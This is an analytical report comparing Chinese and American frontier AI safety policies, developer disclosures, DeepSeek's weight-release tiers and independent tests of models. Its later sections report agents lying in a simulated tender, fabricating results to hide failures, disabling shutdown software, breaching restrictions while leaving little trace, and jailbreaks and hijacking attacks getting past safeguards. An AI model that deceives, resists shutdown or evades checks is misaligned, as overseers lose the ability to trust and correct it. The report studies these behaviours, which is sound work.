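Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as "a powerful but governable technology", according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. They expect technical standards, regulation and state supervision to contain its dangers. At Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. On this view, a government can promote AI and control it at the same time. Wen argues that safety does not hold back innovation, because unsafe innovation does more damage and so may not be worth having.

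The government says it gives development and safety equal weight. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated this in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). TC260 uses the same formula in Framework 3.0, but in the same sentence calls innovation and development the "first priority". According to AI Safety in China, one state-affiliated think tank accepted that highly advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That report predates the agent break-outs of summer 2026. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

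The Chinese state was unsympathetic to the American executives who asked for slower development later that month. An editorial in the state newspaper China Daily called the appeals by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Global Times, another state newspaper, accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook". Guo criticised "fearmongering" on 14 September, but the next day he also called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from getting out of control.

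The accusation is not absurd, because the three companies lead the field and rules they drafted among themselves could suit them better than companies trying to catch up. But if American companies slowed down alone, Chinese developers would have more time to close the gap. The accusation makes sense only if the slowdown comes with restrictions on China, and Global Times alleged that the real aim was to hold China back with "technological barriers". Beijing's suspicion of the companies is therefore weak evidence of how serious it thinks the danger is.

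Tse gives a calmer account, saying that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and prioritise them. Framework 3.0 supports him, since most of the dangers it lists would be familiar to American safety researchers. The proposed remedies differ more. Anthropic wants embedded evaluators and a coordinated pace, while Chinese officials prefer standards, security assessments and outside testing, and have not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies. However, Tse was describing the views of experts, who do not decide in either country how much growth to give up for safety.

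### State duties and market pressure

A Chinese company cannot skip registration to get ahead of a domestic rival, because both must register. State requirements can also delay the whole industry. In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, even though ChatGPT was already attracting users abroad. On content safety, Chinese developers are therefore less exposed to market pressure than American ones, which mostly set their own rules on what a chatbot may say.

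No Chinese rule requires developers to test for frontier risks, such as whether a model could help design a pathogen. If DeepSeek spent a month testing its next model for this, Alibaba would not have to do the same. California's SB 53 now places a firmer duty on the largest American developers by holding them to their own safety frameworks, and China has no equivalent law.

Developers face pressure from the state as well as from customers to release useful products soon. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the "AI+" policy to spread AI throughout society. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) describes the intended result as a "flywheel" in which innovation and adoption drive each other.

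Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, thinks Beijing is more patient than this suggests. She sees the AI race as a decade-long contest over whose technology the developing world will use and who will write the rules. She thinks this explains both the tighter regulation and a willingness to slow model releases. If she is right, Chinese leaders have time to hold a model back until its safeguards are ready. But free, downloadable models are also a good way to win users in poorer countries, and the binding rules on chatbots do not cover those models.

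The balance could change quickly. Officials took only weeks in early 2026 to issue security warnings and draft guidance on OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. In October the government introduced export controls on AI, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described in a headline as "not the end of open weight". The mandatory agent standard may matter more for domestic competition. If its drafters include a test of whether an agent can escape its sandbox, every developer it covers will have to pay for the test, so none will fall behind its Chinese rivals by running it.

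## What Chinese developers publish, promise and do

No Chinese rule requires developers to publish tests for frontier risk, so companies largely decide what to disclose. Until the autumn of 2026 they disclosed very little. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Only nine of those models had a result by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The other 13 presumably came with some statement about safety but no specific result.

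### What the count measured

The nine developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site, the researchers listed 741 product models and 116 research models, then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results. They counted a result if it gave a figure or a substantive finding about a named model, on topics from toxic output and privacy to dangerous capabilities. They did not count general claims that a company had trained its model to be safe.

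SemiAnalysis also did not apply a flagship model's result to that model's other sizes and versions. If a company released a model in eight sizes and published thorough tests of only the largest, SemiAnalysis would count one disclosure and seven gaps, even though the smaller models are probably less dangerous. This lowers the percentage most for companies that release many sizes, and SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety.

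The 3.6% also includes models from 2021 and 2022 that were too weak to pose much frontier risk. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, and their share would probably also look low if it had counted all their small and experimental models too. More worryingly, the firm found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities across cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports with some of their major models.

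Companies may have run unpublished tests. DeepSeek apparently did, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025). Digitimes notes that their scope and timing are unknown. DeepSeek published more on content safety in a 2025 paper in *Nature*. Its R1 and V3 models scored slightly above the average on six safety benchmarks, in a group that included OpenAI and Anthropic models. However, tech360.tv reports that DeepSeek found R1 "relatively unsafe" without its external risk controls. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those controls.

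### DeepSeek's policy on withholding weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy that deals with this problem. The policy covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation such as large-scale deception, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models. It uses the comparison to assign the new model one of three levels. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026) and ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describe these levels in similar terms.

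| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Follow its standard procedures |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse how close the model is to the company's red lines, reduce the risks, test without filters, consider a staged release and get its ethics committee's approval |
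| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Show and document a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and get the committee's approval |

A red line is a level of danger DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The company rates each area separately because a model that is mediocre overall may still be unusually good at, say, hacking. An L3 rating in any one area puts the weights under the strictest rule.

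Before DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, it must test the model with its online service's filters switched off, TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports. It approves online service and open weights separately, so a model may pass for one and fail for the other. If DeepSeek cannot show a sufficient safety margin, it may delay the weights, substitute another version or limit particular abilities, according to Inc. Russia (2026). It could still sell access to the model online, where it can monitor requests and update its filters. That would make some customers more dependent on DeepSeek's service, so withholding weights could bring in money as well as reduce risk.

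### How the policy compares with American frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that frameworks generally include conditions under which the developer would halt development or deployment. News reports on DeepSeek's policy describe conditions only for releasing a model, not for stopping its training.

The thresholds also work differently. OpenAI's High and Critical levels depend on what a model can do, regardless of what rivals have released, while DeepSeek's depend on how its model compares with other companies' models, so its policy has something like a competitor clause built in. Suppose the strongest open-weight model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks and the best closed model solves 80. A DeepSeek model that solves 60 is at L2. If Moonshot then publishes the weights of a model that solves 65, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs a red-line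 analysis, although it is as good at hacking as before.

A reasonable argument for this is that attackers gain little from a weaker model if they can already download a stronger one. But that holds only if the stronger model was safe enough to publish, or if nothing can now be done about it. A rival that carelessly publishes a strong model could lower the requirements for everyone who uses this method. The red lines are meant to be a fixed limit, but DeepSeek does not have to check an L1 model against them.

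Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published a week before the policy, suggests that the policy would do little to restrict DeepSeek at present. The evaluators found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best open-weight and the best closed models in every area they tested. By that measure, V4 Pro would be at L1 in all of those areas, and DeepSeek could publish its weights under standard procedures.

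Much of the policy depends on DeepSeek's own judgement. The company bases its red lines mainly on expert opinion and an emerging international discussion, according to Actualno (2026), a Bulgarian news site. DeepSeek also decides what safety margin is sufficient and need not publish the full analysis. According to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*, the ethics committee has at least seven members and may include outside experts, but it is still part of the company. American frameworks have similar weaknesses. xAI (2025), for example, describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". The main difference is that SB 53 legally requires the largest American developers to follow their frameworks.

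Outsiders will still be able to check some of what DeepSeek does, because each future model card must state which risks the company evaluated and why it published the model. DeepSeek also promises to keep the teams that test models independent of those that release them, and to review the policy at least once a year. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that the company has not yet withheld any model under the policy.

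DeepSeek commissioned and paid for Concordia AI's assessment, whereas METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses. But the evaluators designed and ran the tests themselves, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. SecureBio has less freedom, because it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Concordia's evaluators could use the model only through its online interface, so they learned nothing about how DeepSeek supervises models during development.

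### What the other developers disclosed in 2026

Several other Chinese companies announced safety measures in the autumn of 2026. In a Bloomberg Opinion column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) lists most of these measures and concludes that the companies are "getting more serious". Outsiders can verify much more about some of the measures than others.

Alibaba introduced new guardrails for its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. It also reduced its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Actualno. Keeping the weights private lets Alibaba control how people use the model, but safety was probably not the main motive. Chinese lab leaders told a visiting analyst in July that Alibaba's more closed approach was a business decision (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Alibaba still publishes smaller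 models, including Qwen4-35B-A3B in December.

Tencent disclosed the most about a single model, publishing an 81-page system card for Hy4 with independent evaluations of frontier risks. Thorbecke says no major Chinese AI company had done this before. The card makes specific claims that outsiders can dispute, unlike Tencent's general safety framework for data, algorithms and operations. It appeared after SemiAnalysis had finished its count, so it is not among the 31 results. Tencent also reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its recent models.

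Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October. When a developer removes an ability from the model itself, downloaded copies lack it too, at least until someone trains it back in. Mint reports that Moonshot also began a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons. The review shows that Moonshot responds to outside criticism, but not that it would have found the problem itself.

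Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before publishing the weights in stages. Staged release lets a company look for misuse before it has released everything. Z.ai's co-founder, Tang Jie, has said that making recursive self-improvement safe will require international cooperation. That is only a public statement, but few Chinese executives have named the risk so directly.

Thorbecke's list omits MiniMax and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Both were among the nine developers in the SemiAnalysis count, which found that, as of mid-September, no major Chinese developer had published tests across all three kinds of frontier risk. MiniMax released a new flagship model, M4, in early December. TechNode's headline for the launch mentions how much text the model can handle and its support for Chinese chips.

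### Whether the signatories kept their promises

Z.ai and 01.AI both signed the Seoul commitments, and Z.ai's safety framework was due by February 2025. AI Frontiers reported later in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, though it called compliance elsewhere "patchy". Z.ai still had no framework when Stelling and colleagues published their study that December. Z.ai's security review of GLM 5.3 is the kind of work a framework would require, but outsiders can't learn from it in advance what result would stop a release.

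Companies could keep the Chinese industry's own commitments of December 2024 more easily, because they contain few specific duties. Seven of the nine developers in the SemiAnalysis count had signed, all except Moonshot and StepFun. One specific duty is to have specialists attack a model before release, and DeepSeek says it runs such tests throughout development. For most of the others, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests were done. The count suggests that the signatories did not think their promise of openness required them to publish safety results.

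The industry alliance that issued the commitments brings companies into CAICT's safety tests, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so it would be well placed to check whether companies keep them. But because CAICT seldom names the models it tests, the results rarely show which companies kept their commitments.

Whether a company signed safety commitments has not been a good guide to what it did later. DeepSeek did not sign at Seoul, and AI Frontiers noted its absence when companies renewed the domestic commitments in July 2025, but it later published a policy with clearer conditions for release than the domestic commitments contain. Moonshot was not among the first signatories of the Seoul or domestic commitments, yet it reduced its model's cyber abilities. Z.ai made the most demanding promise of the three companies and missed its deadline.

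### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework well before any of these companies. It is a state-backed research institute that trains its own open-weight models, called InternLM. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI issued a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which looks at where a model will run, who might misuse it and what it can do. Yellow lines mark specific ways that serious harm could come about, and red lines mark outcomes that nobody should accept. These lines divide models into three zones:

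- In the green zone, a developer may release the model as usual and continue to monitor it.
- In the yellow zone, the developer must strengthen safeguards and control how people use the model.
- In the red zone, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

The framework therefore includes a pause condition that can apply during development. The laboratory also tested a range of Chinese and foreign models and found that none had crossed a red line. Some had crossed yellow lines, but not for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. AI Frontiers reports that the laboratory used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the risks the laboratory studied and the methods it used had moved closer to British and American practice.

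DeepSeek's policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the framework, so the laboratory has influenced at least one company. But it cannot make anyone follow the framework. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a company's unreleased model, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a service. The laboratory also develops models and does commercial work, so companies may not want to give a competitor access to their unreleased models.

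Because the laboratory receives state support and does not depend on releasing a popular chatbot, it should not count as evidence of how careful Chinese companies are. But its work does show that Chinese developers could have obtained methods for testing frontier risk from a domestic institute by mid-2025, so lack of know-how is a poor excuse for publishing nothing after that.

### Money, chips and open weights

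Most Chinese developers have less money for safety work than their American rivals because they earn little from chatbots at home. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese customers pay for AI video but not much for text, and that foreign customers now bring in most of the growth. Developers also face several competitors with similar products. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable models, which they release with open weights. If one raises its prices to pay for more testing, customers can switch to another or run a free model themselves.

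American export controls also raise costs for Chinese developers. Practitioners at the Shanghai conference said Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Chinese companies therefore still train many of their frontier models on Nvidia hardware outside China, and their engineers spend time adapting models to domestic chips. Several people told Graylin that the chip shortage leaves less computing power for safety tests and encourages companies to cut corners.

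The argument is convenient for companies that want the controls lifted, and they might well use extra chips to train larger models instead of running more tests. A shortage of chips may explain why a company runs fewer tests, but not why it keeps the results private, since publishing them takes almost no computing power. Concordia AI's assessment also shows that outsiders can do a good deal of testing through a model's ordinary online interface.

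Open weights have been the Chinese developers' main way to win users abroad. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says that many Chinese labs started by building on Meta's open Llama models, and that open-weight models soon became central to AI in China. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence, so businesses could run it on their own machines and cloud companies could sell access to it. *Two Loops* (2026), written for a US congressional commission on China (USCC), leaves open whether China chose open development or adapted to a shortage of chips. Either way, a company that withholds weights gives up part of what attracted its users, and Inc. Russia names Alibaba and Moonshot as the obvious alternatives to DeepSeek.

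Stock markets are a newer influence. Z.ai became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public when it listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, at a value of about $7 billion, according to CAISI. It has since announced plans to list in Shanghai too. Graylin says Beijing is reluctant to let leading companies list abroad. Shanghai's STAR Market accepts companies that are not yet profitable, but investors there pay less per dollar of earnings than investors elsewhere.

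Investors may also affect how much companies disclose. Sarah Sun, who heads the non-profit AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, told the South China Morning Post that American companies publish risk assessments partly to help them raise money. The experts Digitimes cites say Chinese companies keep quiet because officials are alert to AI's dangers and bad news could damage market confidence.

DeepSeek was long an exception because its founder's hedge fund funded it, so it needed neither outside investors nor a profit. By November 2026 it also had outside investors, including Tencent and state-owned carriers. Graylin says it still has no conventional business model. He describes it as partly state-owned and thinks its valuation depends on expected state support.

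DeepSeek published almost nothing about frontier risk while it had the least need to please investors. It published its policy and an outside assessment only after taking outside money. The timing does not prove that the investors asked for either, but freedom from investors had not been enough to make the company open. This is evidence against blaming weak safety practice entirely on market pressure.

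### Indifferent or just quiet

Chinese companies may have published so little for so long because they care less about frontier risk than the leading American companies do. Or they may have cared about as much but disclosed less while their models were further from being dangerous.

Graylin's conversations in July 2026 support the first explanation. He found that Chinese frontier labs generally treated safety as a matter of compliance and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Clement Neo, co-founder of the testing company Neo Research, reached a similar view after testing Chinese models. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, he said Western labs such as Anthropic had invested heavily in alignment research, while Chinese labs had focused mainly on capability benchmarks.

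There is also evidence for the second explanation. DeepSeek reportedly tested for frontier risk in private, and more than a year later Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's latest model was still behind the frontier. Evidence from other countries also suggests that nationality is not the main cause. The Future of Life Institute calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one", and gave its lowest score to Mistral, which also publishes open weights and trails the leading American developers.

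But private tests do little for people who download a model, because they cannot take precautions against a weakness they do not know about. Being behind the frontier is also a weaker excuse than it was, because Chinese models now write code and operate software by themselves as well as answer questions, and an attacker does not need the world's best model to do serious damage.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and Z.ai all announced safety measures within a few months of each other in the autumn of 2026, as the gap closed. This is roughly what we would expect if they had only been waiting for their models to become dangerous. But the government was also increasing pressure at the time, so companies that treat safety as compliance would have had good reason to act before the rules arrived. The government had published Framework 3.0 in September and introduced export controls on AI in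 October, and officials had announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI systems.

Most of the leading Chinese developers probably gave frontier risk a lower priority than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did until at least mid-2026. Secrecy alone does not explain what their own contacts told Graylin. But the measures since then, especially Tencent's system card and DeepSeek's commissioned assessment, are too specific to dismiss as public relations. DeepSeek's policy will test its priorities when one of its models reaches L3, because the company may then have to withhold the model's weights while Moonshot or Alibaba publishes theirs.

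## How US and Chinese models compare when tested

Outsiders can test a model as soon as it is on sale or free to download, even if its developer has published nothing about safety. These tests are a useful check on policies because they show how the released model behaves. A developer with no safety framework may still have trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, and a long framework does not guarantee that a model will obey its users. But a test covers only one version of one model on a chosen set of tasks, so it cannot show what the company would do if its next model were far more dangerous.

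### Why one good score does not imply another

Testers mainly use four kinds of test. Refusal tests measure how often a model turns down harmful requests, and jailbreak tests repeat those requests with tricks meant to get around the refusals. Capability tests give the model a dangerous task, such as breaking into a simulated network, and measure how far it gets. Agent tests give the model tools and a longer job, and check for deception, disobedience or resistance to shutdown. Some agent tests also check whether an attacker can hijack the model by hiding instructions in an email or document it reads.

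A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers made 30 openly malicious hacking requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. They then gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without mentioning any malicious purpose. It never refused, so an attacker would have got its help by leaving out the motive.

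A weak model can also make its developer look cautious. A model that cannot build a serious cyberattack will get a reassuring capability score even if its developer has done nothing about safety. The developer's next model may be able to build one, and would then need safeguards that nobody has tested.

### Hacking ability

CAISI's recent work on Chinese models has focused on cyberattacks. In September 2026 it judged Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released by then, a finding that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites in a joint report with the House select committee on China. Z.ai published its own scores for the model in August, but CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* notes that nobody had independently verified them.

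Several testers have used ExploitBench, a public benchmark that measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks. For its runs, CAISI switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78.0% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | CAISI |
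| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute |
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | CAISI |

GLM-5.2 appears twice because its score varied between evaluations, so a difference of two or three points means little. The increase from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is much larger. Z.ai says it used the same base model for both and trained the newer one on longer and more varied tasks. If Z.ai's figures are right, further training more than doubled the score in two months.

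Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out between the two GLM models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so real networks would be harder to attack. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

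Estimates of how far Chinese models trail US models vary by task. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in general ability. On cyber tasks, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. The four-month estimate comes from 70 separate tasks and the seven-month estimate from simulated networks. AISI has less confidence in the seven-month estimate because it is based on fewer scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026).

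The House committee argues that one can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, which suggests the old assumption was still roughly right. But six months gives defenders little time to repair software, so the committee has reason to worry even if its claim about the gap is too strong.

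### How earlier models did

The 2025 evaluations are now mostly useful as history. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with leading American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Agents built on them were about 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. In November, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable model from a Chinese company when it was released.

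By mid-2026, the figure of 12 was a poor guide to Chinese agents in general. When CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July, none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to search for stronger attacks, and GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American models. These results do not show that DeepSeek had fixed the problem in its own models. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every misuse request that testers made.

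### The safeguards on GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. It also planned to offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users. As described, these protections resemble those OpenAI and Anthropic use for their strongest models.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think cheap Chinese models are dangerous. They also know Claude's defences well, and a company is unlikely to publicise attacks that beat its own product. The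 exact percentages therefore need independent confirmation, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused the ten attack-building tasks, which makes the general result believable.

The security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes successful multistage attacks and, in separate tests, cases in which the model violated its instructions.

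The House committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from the downloaded weights costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. It also cites public reports that whoever breached several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

### Bare weights against filtered services

CAISI tested the safeguards of American and Chinese models under different conditions. It tested the American models as customers get them, with the developer's filters on. It downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers without extra filters. It did not test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's online services, and it warns that doing so might have given different results, especially on safeguards.

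The comparison is a fair measure of what an attacker can get, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters, while nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can do this with their flagship models. But it is a poor measure of how carefully each developer trained its model. Suppose two models each answer 40 of 100 dangerous questions, and one developer adds a filter that blocks 35 of the 40. The filtered model would then answer five and the other 40, even though the developers had trained them equally well.

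CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than the American ones. CAISI did not publish how much of the difference came from the filters. These safeguard tests included only closed American models, though open-weight ones would have made a good control. Still, a developer that publishes its weights can make up for the missing filters only by training the model to be more cautious or by removing the dangerous ability.

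### Models of unequal ability

Comparing a strong model with a weak one distorts results in both directions. In the ExploitBench tests, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. That result alone doesn't show that Kimi K3 is safer, because it tried everything the testers asked of it, and the American models are normally available only with filters.

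It is fairer to compare models of similar ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier and was among the American models in CAISI's safeguard tests. The difference in safeguards is therefore unlikely to exist only because American models are stronger, though the filters could still explain it.

### Who does the testing

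CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List. Americans would then have needed a licence to use those companies' software, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Critical test results could help officials justify listing them. Chris Fall resigned as CAISI's director in July 2026 after three months, the third head to leave in about a year.

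CAISI's choice of which evaluations to publish may matter more than how it scores each test. Officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing evaluations, but it later released reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so the instruction, if given, evidently did not cover Chinese models. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none (Gökkoyun, 2026, *Google, Microsoft ve xAI, ABD'ye yapay zeka modelleri için test erişimi sağlayacak*). It should therefore be able to publish more about American models than it does.

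CAISI's broader claim that Chinese models were falling further behind is open to doubt. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as close to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI placed it nearer to the older GPT-5, a difference one would expect from their interests.

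Concordia AI, the Beijing-based group that assessed V4 Pro for DeepSeek, has little reason to help Washington justify restrictions. It also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, a broader range than CAISI's recent work. The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, followed models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In its paid assessment, Concordia agreed with the American and British agencies that V4 Pro was behind the best closed models in dangerous capabilities. GLM-5.3 was also well behind Mythos 5 at building attacks, by Z.ai's own figures. Testers with such different interests are unlikely to share the same bias, so their agreement on who leads is more reliable than any one estimate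 of the gap.

### Agents that deceive, overstep or resist shutdown

Agents' behaviour differs less by country. Reuters' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme, just like their US rivals* examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or pushed against limits. In a simulated business tender, agents using models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about what they could do, and kept up the deception when told to try again. In another test, agents invented results and files to hide that they had failed.

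Most of these cases came from controlled experiments, many of which researchers had designed to provoke failures, so the number of studies doesn't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Developers outside China built some of the agents using Chinese models. Reuters found no evidence that any of the agents had escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown on their own.

In October, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published results from 34 tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests when it was only warned that shutdown was coming. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2.56%, or about one run in 39, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja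 sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*. The researchers attributed the behaviour to a drive to finish the job and did not claim that the model consciously wanted to survive.

On a long task, the model also stopped another agent's program after the testers had told it not to interfere. In other tests it got around restrictions and left so little trace that a check at the end might have missed the breach. It still did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 versions in several areas, including blackmail scenarios and access to dangerous tools. DeepSeek did not give Fangcun money, free computing power or special access. The main caveat is that the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use.

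Fangcun's reported figures compare the model only with its predecessors, so they don't show whether an American model would have done better. American agents have similar faults. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in the British institute's simulation, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have broken into real organisations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Reuters that the Chinese cases show the same warning signs "in less capable systems". He did not think them particularly dangerous yet, but expected misbehaviour to become harder to handle as agents improve.

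The absence of known Chinese escapes could have two explanations. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers might need to make further advances before encountering such cases. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that incidents in China might not become public. Xu's explanation fits the capability results, and Singer's fits how little Chinese developers have disclosed, so the lack of reported escapes is weak evidence that these developers supervise their agents better.

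### How much of the policy gap reaches the models

The leading American companies' more detailed policies correspond to stronger safeguards on the services they sell. The evidence is strongest for biological questions and help with building cyberattacks. It covers Anthropic and OpenAI much better than Meta or xAI, whose models were not in CAISI's safeguard comparison. It therefore does not establish a difference between the two countries as a whole.

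The policy gap is much less visible in how agents behave. Anthropic and OpenAI have written far more than Chinese developers about loss of control, but their agents also deceive and exceed their instructions. A filter can block a question about a pathogen, but no company has found an equally dependable way to keep an agent within its instructions over a long task.

Even if Z.ai adopted Anthropic's framework word for word, some of the difference in safeguards would remain as long as Z.ai kept publishing the weights of its strongest models. To separate the effect of open weights from that of careful training, researchers would have to compare American and Chinese open-weight models of similar ability, all without filters.

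## Why competition might weaken safety, and why it might not

Many people inside and outside the AI industry expect competition to make developers less careful over the years, even if their founders sincerely want to be careful. The argument does not require anyone to act in bad faith:

1. Safety work costs a company time and money.
2. A rival that skips the work can release sooner or charge less.
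3. Customers and investors move to the rival.
4. The careful company has to cut its own safety work to keep up, or it shrinks.
5. Over the years, companies promote managers who deliver quickly and hire people who are comfortable with that. Staff who would have objected leave or never apply.

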